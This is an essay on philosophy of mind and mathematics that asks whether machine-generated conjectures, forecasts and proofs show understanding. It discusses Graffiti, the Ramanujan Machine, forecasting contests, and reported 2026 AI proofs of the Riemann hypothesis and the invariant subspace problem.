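Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, favours unconscious work, mainly because of experiments in which the break starts as soon as people have read the problem. They have had no time to get stuck on a bad idea, so they have nothing to gain from forgetting one. In a commentary with the same title, Yuan and Shen (2016) agree that unconscious work is an important explanation when the task is to think of many ideas, such as new uses for an everyday object, but say the mechanism is still unclear. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* makes the stronger claim that people working on insight problems search analytically for the solution without being aware of it.

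If "brick" brings "doorstop" to mind after a break, one word may simply have activated the other, without the person working anything out. Good evidence of an unconscious analytic search would be much better evidence of unconscious thought, because such a search has to respond to what the problem is about. It would show that people can work out something new without experiencing the steps. But Searle could accept all of this, because everyone in these studies was a conscious person who eventually became aware of the solution. The experiments can refute the claim that new content must begin in experience, but not the claim that only a conscious being can have such content.

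### Would consciousness be enough?

Even if a machine were conscious, it might not mean what it said. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and intends to draw each sign, but doesn't mean anything by the text, even though an Egyptologist can read it. Searle's man in the Chinese room is also conscious, but doesn't understand the Chinese he writes.

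Krzanowski concludes that a language model could be conscious and still mean nothing by what it writes. To mean something, it would have to be committed to how things are, respond to reasons, and be able to recognise its own mistakes. A model might have some experience while writing about coconuts, but that experience might be unrelated to coconuts or to the words.

The example of the copier doesn't refute the phenomenal intentionality theory. Horgan and Tienson would say that the copier lacks the experience of understanding the signs, which an Egyptologist has. They never claimed that having just any experience while writing gives the writing meaning. To refute them, someone would have to describe a person who has the experience of understanding and still means nothing.

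David Papineau comes closer to doing so. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, reports his view that what sensory experiences are like does not by itself give them conditions for being true. On his view, they happen to correlate with things in the world but aren't essentially connected to them. If he is right, even the experience of seeing a red pen needs something more before it can be right or wrong about a pen. Mendelovici disagrees with him about where content comes from, but if something other than experience supplies it, a system without experience might have that too.

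### Intelligence without consciousness

In 2026 Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. According to Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026), they want researchers to assume by default that AI isn't conscious. They argue that intelligence and consciousness are different things, that there are serious objections to the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and that some theories hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

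In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) accepts that today's systems are arguably intelligent in some ways and treats their consciousness as a separate question. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that conscious AI would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

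Fleming objects to the first reason because Seth, Block and Tononi use "intelligence" for "doing, or performing functions", which covers every capacity that a psychologist could measure. They would count any ability a machine showed as more intelligence, so no test of its abilities could be evidence that it was conscious. Yet scientists study human consciousness by comparing what people do consciously with what they do unconsciously. This work has linked consciousness to particular functions, such as making information available throughout the mind and monitoring one's own thinking. Fleming thinks we have to find out by experiment whether these functions depend on biology.

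Anthropic found that Claude has internal states it can use for many different purposes. For Fleming, a function like this is at least the right sort of thing to investigate, but by the definition he criticises, it could only be a further sign of intelligence. Seth could reply that the relevant evidence concerns how a system is built and whether it resembles a living thing, and his view allows for such evidence. Fleming's objection also does not refute the other two reasons, though he doubts that anyone has shown that silicon couldn't do what the relevant biology does.

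Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, thinks nobody can currently settle whether an AI system is conscious, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness and existing theories can imply different answers for the same system. Most experts doubt that current AI is conscious but are less sure about future systems. Asking a chatbot doesn't help much, since its developers train how it talks about itself.

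If Seth, Block and Tononi are right, a machine's novel statements are no evidence that it is conscious. Something is evidence of consciousness only if it is more likely to come from a conscious system than from an unconscious one. If an unconscious machine with the same abilities would be just as likely to write a conjecture, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the machine was conscious should still think so after reading it. Fleming could allow that it might count for something if producing the conjecture required the machine to monitor its own reasoning. But the evidence would be the monitoring, which researchers would have to look for separately, because the sentence could be the same without it.

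None of this settles whether the machine understands the conjecture. Someone who agrees with Seth, Block and Tononi should conclude that it probably doesn't if they also accept step 5. If they reject step 5, they can still think that the machine has beliefs about a planet and can explain why it must be there.

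## What do machine-made forecasts, conjectures and proofs show?

Galle tested Leverrier's conjecture by pointing a telescope at the sky, and he didn't need to know what had gone on in Leverrier's mind. People can likewise test a machine's forecasts, conjectures and proofs without knowing what went on inside the machine. A reader's generosity can make a meaningless text seem meaningful, but it can't make a forecast come true or a proof valid. It is less clear what success shows about the machine, because some very simple programs have made good conjectures.

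### Conjectures from simple programs

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described a program called AM. It started with about 115 elementary concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. From these it arrived at numbers, multiplication and divisors. One rule was to examine cases where a function takes extreme values, which led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. It also proposed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have called Goldbach's conjecture since the eighteenth century. AM couldn't prove anything, and nearly everything it found was already known.

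AM's contribution is hard to separate from Lenat's, because he watched it run and named the concepts he recognised. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown traced much of its success to the programming language Lisp. AM made new concepts by slightly changing short Lisp programs, and because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change often produced something mathematically meaningful. A good part of the content therefore came from Lisp's designers.

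Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the 1980s, made new conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The program calculates various numbers for each graph in a stored collection and looks for inequalities between these numbers that hold for every graph in the collection. One early conjecture was that a connected graph's average distance is never greater than its independence number. The distance between two points is the number of lines on the shortest route between them, and the independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

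Countless inequalities hold for any small collection of graphs, and most are dull. Fajtlowicz later added a filter called Dalmatian, which keeps an inequality only if it passes two tests. No stored graph may break it, and for at least one stored graph it must set a tighter limit than every inequality kept so far. The table applies this filter, from top to bottom, to four possible upper limits on the average distance:

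| Quantity | Four points, all joined | Star with three arms | Chain of four | Chain of eight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 3 | |
| Limit: greatest distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Keep |
| Limit: number of points minus one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | Discard, never tighter |
| Limit: most lines at any point | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Discard, false for the last graph |
| Limit: independence number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Keep, tighter for both chains |

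Four graphs imply nothing about the infinitely many others, so the surviving conjecture goes beyond the information in the collection. It also depends on that information in the right way, because without the chain of eight, the filter would have kept the false limit in the fourth row.

The test proposed earlier was to change a speaker's information and see whether the new statement changes as it should. Graffiti passes, yet nobody thinks it understands graphs. Fajtlowicz chose the quantities and the filter, and the stored numbers are about graphs because he used them to describe graphs. So passing the test on one narrow subject shows only that a procedure responds to evidence, and someone else may have devised that procedure.

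The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel described in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as *e* and π. It calculates a great many continued fractions to a few digits, does the same for simple expressions containing the constant, and looks for matches. It then recalculates each match to many more digits, which eliminates most coincidences. One formula it found is

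*e*/(*e* − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))

Stopping at the 8 gives 3.78443 on the right side, compared with 3.78442 on the left. This agreement supports the formula but doesn't prove it. Mathematicians have since proved several of the program's formulas.

Frankfurt complained that Peirce never explained where guesses come from. In these programs, they come from a large set of possible statements that people describe and the program searches with a filter. A conjecture can therefore be new, correct and interesting even though the program that produced it doesn't understand it in any of the four senses.

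### Forecasts of events that hadn't happened

Graffiti deals only with graphs, whereas forecasting contests cover elections, prices, wars and science. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports on the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took its top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI.

Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, they had led by 20 points. Metaculus normally scores a forecast as 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On that scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots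 did, while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

This kind of scoring penalizes bluffing. A forecaster who always says "90%" but is right only half the time averages 100 × (0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1), or about −120. One who admits ignorance by always saying "50%" scores about −69. A system that presented guesses as near-certainties would soon fall behind, so the results show that the best bots aren't merely fabricating.

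Forecasts also satisfy step 1 better than almost any other text, since no training text contains next month's news and nothing in the input implies it. But whoever wrote the question supplied the proposition, and the bot only adds a probability. It may get that probability simply by finding a bookmaker's odds or assuming that things will stay as they are. A weather service's computer model predicts rain better than most people can, but nobody thinks it believes rain is coming.

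The contest results are stronger evidence than Graffiti's conjectures or a weather model's predictions because the questions cover a range of subjects and no one wrote a separate procedure for each question. This supports the extra premise that step 2 needs, that the system uses general procedures of its own. To test whether those procedures respond to the details of a question, researchers could add an invented news report to a bot's sources and measure how much each of its forecasts changes.

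### Creative synthesis and groundless fabrication

Nobody can score a new scientific concept this way, because there may be no agreed fact to compare it with. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to create new scientific concepts in three technical fields. They collected 32,400 outputs and used measures of novelty and verifiability to distinguish "creative synthesis" from "groundless fabrication". They also gathered 1,080 human judgments.

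Creative synthesis made up 4.7% of the outputs. It still appeared when the researchers changed the model, the field, the way of generating ideas or the embedding (the method of turning texts into numbers for comparison). In another test, the models approximated some concepts that scientists had introduced after the models' training data ended.

That last experiment is the most informative, because the later scientific literature provides a check that the model couldn't have copied. But Yan and colleagues report the success only for "controlled combinatorial settings", and whoever narrows down which ideas to combine has already made part of the discovery. The 4.7% is weaker evidence, because people judged at most one in 30 outputs, and a concept can look well founded and still be useless. Sorting finished texts also can't fully separate conjectures from fabrications, since the texts alone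 don't show what grounds the model had.

Still, the study is a reason not to dismiss everything a model makes up. If about one idea in twenty deserves a second look, a filter as good as Graffiti's would be very valuable.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

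On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A week earlier forecasters had still expected a solution in about 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof came with a four-page note but no paper. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

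The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted that statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. The communities close by saying they look forward to work that will explain the new ideas.

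So the proof was correct before anyone could say what its ideas were. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The checkers didn't know either. Lean is reliable because it needs no understanding. It tests each step against fixed rules, much as Searle's man in the Chinese room matches symbols.

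It is also hard to say how much of the proof was Claude's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) thinks current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, and stresses that Alpöge guided the work over months. Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Both can be true, since choosing a promising direction and completing the argument are different contributions.

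### A counterexample in five pages

When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. The axis is called an invariant subspace because the rotation maps it into itself. In any finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every linear transformation has at least one invariant line. Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. A linear transformation there is called a bounded operator if it stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

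*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts earlier mistakes on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper when someone found a gap. Per Enflo also claimed in 2023 that the answer was yes. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, which shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace.

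The paper credits an earlier result by OpenAI's AI, an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces, which OpenAI released in October 2026. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result, and a subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator if every operator commuting with that operator maps the subspace into itself. This was an easier goal, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces can still have invariant ones. Claude was already working on the problem when it read the construction on 5 November, and an internal Claude model had the proof on 14 November.

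Matemáticas y sus fronteras identifies the main technical difference. Both constructions assemble an operator *T* from blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart by means of projections that commute with *T*, and it is easy to see why that could never have settled the harder problem. Let *P* be the projection onto one block. For any vector *x* in the block, *Px* = *x*, so

*Tx* = *TPx* = *PTx*

*P* sends everything into the block, so the right-hand side lies there. *T* therefore maps the block into itself, which makes the block an invariant subspace. Claude's construction instead links copies of a block by small disturbances, which leaves no commuting projection to produce an invariant subspace in this way.

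Here is how the two proofs compare:

| | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspace problem |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Lean code and a short note | Five-page paper and Lean code |
| Lines of Lean | 17 million | 3,753 |
| Who found the argument | Alpöge and Claude, over months | An internal Claude model, building on OpenAI's construction |
| Explanation for readers | Came later | Came with the proof |

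*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 3,753 lines of code, ran them through three independent checkers and confirmed that the code's statement is about Hilbert space. No machine checks that the Lean version matches the paper, and the two differ slightly, for example by a factor of two in one estimate. But the paper is five pages long, so people can read it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of the construction. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, went through the proof line by line in a video lasting over an hour. He accepted it, though Lausson (2026) reports in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* that he was wary of the computer verification.

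### Proving an old conjecture and making a new one

Neither proof introduced a new conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis appears in a vast number of texts, and people had already claimed both answers to the invariant subspace problem. Also, if the axioms of mathematics count as input, every theorem can be deduced from the input, so neither proof contains a novel statement in the sense of step 1.

By that standard the Riemann hypothesis wasn't novel either, because it follows from axioms that mathematicians accept. For mathematics, it would make more sense to count a statement as novel if its producer hasn't yet deduced it when putting it forward. Finding a proof usually involves many such statements. Before anyone proves it, "an operator made of linked blocks will have no invariant subspace" is a guess that may turn out false.

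A model can also test its own results. According to Anthropic, in August 2026 Claude found a new result about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, while attempting something else. It had other copies of itself look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers for earlier discoveries of it. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the work. A careful person would handle a conjecture this way, but software following a checklist could do the same.

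Another kind of novelty, seeing that something can be made into a mathematical object, comes before any conjecture. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before he could prove anything, Turing had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rule book could become such an object. Neither of the 2026 proofs shows that a machine can take this step, since people had already defined the zeta function and Hilbert space. Alpöge thinks the difficulty of his proof is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

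### Does a proof need readers who understand it?

Most of the public dispute over these results has been about what people understand. Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that in the late 1920s or so, mathematicians adopted David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements. The Riemann proof is as good as any other by this definition, but hardly anyone writes proofs as formal sequences.

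De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and had to be in order to justify belief. A proof gives mathematicians a reason to accept a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can each check the proof alone. Formal proofs have seemed ideal because they leave no gaps. Now that machines produce them in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may have to reconsider what they want from a proof.

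They are right that someone who accepts 17 million lines of Lean is trusting the checkers. But a proof that people can understand can still be wrong if nobody checks it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, news also came of a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which readers could follow. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that it proved nothing because it depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

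An intelligible explanation can also come later. Within days, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems wrote under his direction, and Jimmie Adriazola published a 73-page one that lists the steps it assumes without proof. If a proof must be intelligible, the original code either became a proof at some point in late November or never was one, and people have since found another. It seems simpler to say that the code proved the theorem and the explanations helped people understand it. The objection hardly applies to the invariant subspace paper, which mathematicians could read from the start.

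*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration of September 2026 by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, is more about aims than definitions. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks because, in their view, solutions were always just a proxy for understanding.

Tao (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that for centuries, anyone who solved a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, trained students and learned why the answer was right. Solving problems therefore served as a proxy for these other gains. The proxy fails when a machine optimised to solve problems delivers only the solution. Tao divides the work into proof generation, verification, exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians, and "canonicalization", in which the field finds the right proof of a result and makes it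 part of its standard theory. He expects a backlog of proofs at the later stages. He says authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear expert talk on it, and he considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

This is a sensible rule for journals, but it doesn't measure what the machine understands. A proof could be incomplete by Tao's standard even if the machine understands it perfectly, because its readers don't understand it yet. Readers may also come to understand a proof that a mindless search produced. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Nobody concluded that the computer understood maps, even though no one could check all the cases by hand.

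### Is finding the proof a way of understanding it?

If understanding means grasping connections, as Beckmann and Queloz hold, one could reply that finding a proof like Claude's counterexample requires understanding. The four-colour program checked cases that people had set out. Claude had to find the connection between a result on one problem and the solution to another, and it changed the feature that stood in the way.

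In October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a smooth space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He called the solutions deeply creative. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches the same release for methods that others can reuse. For example, the hyperinvariant subspace proof replaces the field's usual tools with a construction that the paper describes as new.

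Copying is a poor explanation of this success. Tao describes a controlled test with ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. Experts judged that at least one of four AI systems had solved seven of them with no more than minor flaws. Machines also arrange familiar material in their own way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results AI and human proofs cite for the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, although Euclid's text is surely in the training data.

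A sceptic can answer that enough searching will find a connection without any grasp of it. AM found the primes by following rules of thumb, and we rarely learn how many attempts a published AI proof required, a complaint Tao makes about most of the evidence. The number matters because a system that tries a million routes and uses Lean to reject the bad ones resembles the Ramanujan Machine, while one that picks a good route early must have something to guide it. But there are far too many possible proofs for blind search to find one this difficult, just as there are too many possible conversations for Block's table to exist. Something narrowed the search. In the invariant subspace case it was probably the model, since Claude wasn't following a mathematician's step-by-step guidance, as far as the paper reports.

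That makes a good case that the model had some explanatory understanding, in a sense that doesn't require consciousness. Questions about variations of the theorem would test this. One could ask, for example, why it says "closed" subspace. For any nonzero vector *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on form a subspace that the operator maps into itself. This subspace is never the whole space, so the theorem would be false without the word "closed". Go Check Yourself confirmed this by computer. A mathematician who understood the proof could explain this immediately and point to where the argument uses the assumption. If Claude could do so for many such changes, including ones that no paper discusses, it would be hard to argue that it had only found a valid string of symbols.

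A system's writing is weaker evidence of whether it understands. Tao finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas, as a person might if they didn't know which parts mattered. But some excellent mathematicians also write badly, and the five-page paper's clarity is only partly due to Claude, because Anthropic's researchers helped improve the wording.

### Popper on what authors don't know

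This may ask too much of machines. Karl Popper argued in his autobiography, *Unended Quest* (1976), that nobody fully understands a theory, including its author. A theory's content includes everything that follows from it, and nobody can work out infinitely many consequences. Some of them concern theories that don't exist yet. Newton's theory is incompatible with Einstein's, so it implies that Einstein's is false, but Newton could not have known that. He also didn't know that his theory gave the wrong motion for Mercury.

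Popper's point means we can't deny that a machine understands its conjecture merely because it has missed some of the consequences, even important ones. The machine also doesn't have to know why the conjecture is true. Riemann plainly understood his hypothesis without knowing why it should be true.

But Riemann did grasp some consequences. He knew that a single zero off the line would refute his hypothesis, and how it related to the primes. Leverrier could say where to point a telescope. All Graffiti can do with its inequality is check it against another graph that someone supplies. So Popper lowers the requirement from grasping all of a statement's consequences to grasping some, and Graffiti still doesn't meet it. Claude can derive consequences from a statement and look for counterexamples, so it may meet the requirement, depending on how many consequences it can find and how reliably.

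The same point also weakens a common argument in favour of machines, that the depth of their results shows understanding. Popper thought that statements have content whether or not anyone grasps it, and gave the example of a computer printing tables of logarithms that nobody ever reads. If a theory contains far more than its author put there, its depth is a poor measure of the author's understanding. A conjecture from Graffiti may have important consequences for a whole branch of mathematics even though Graffiti understood it no better than the conjectures it discarded.
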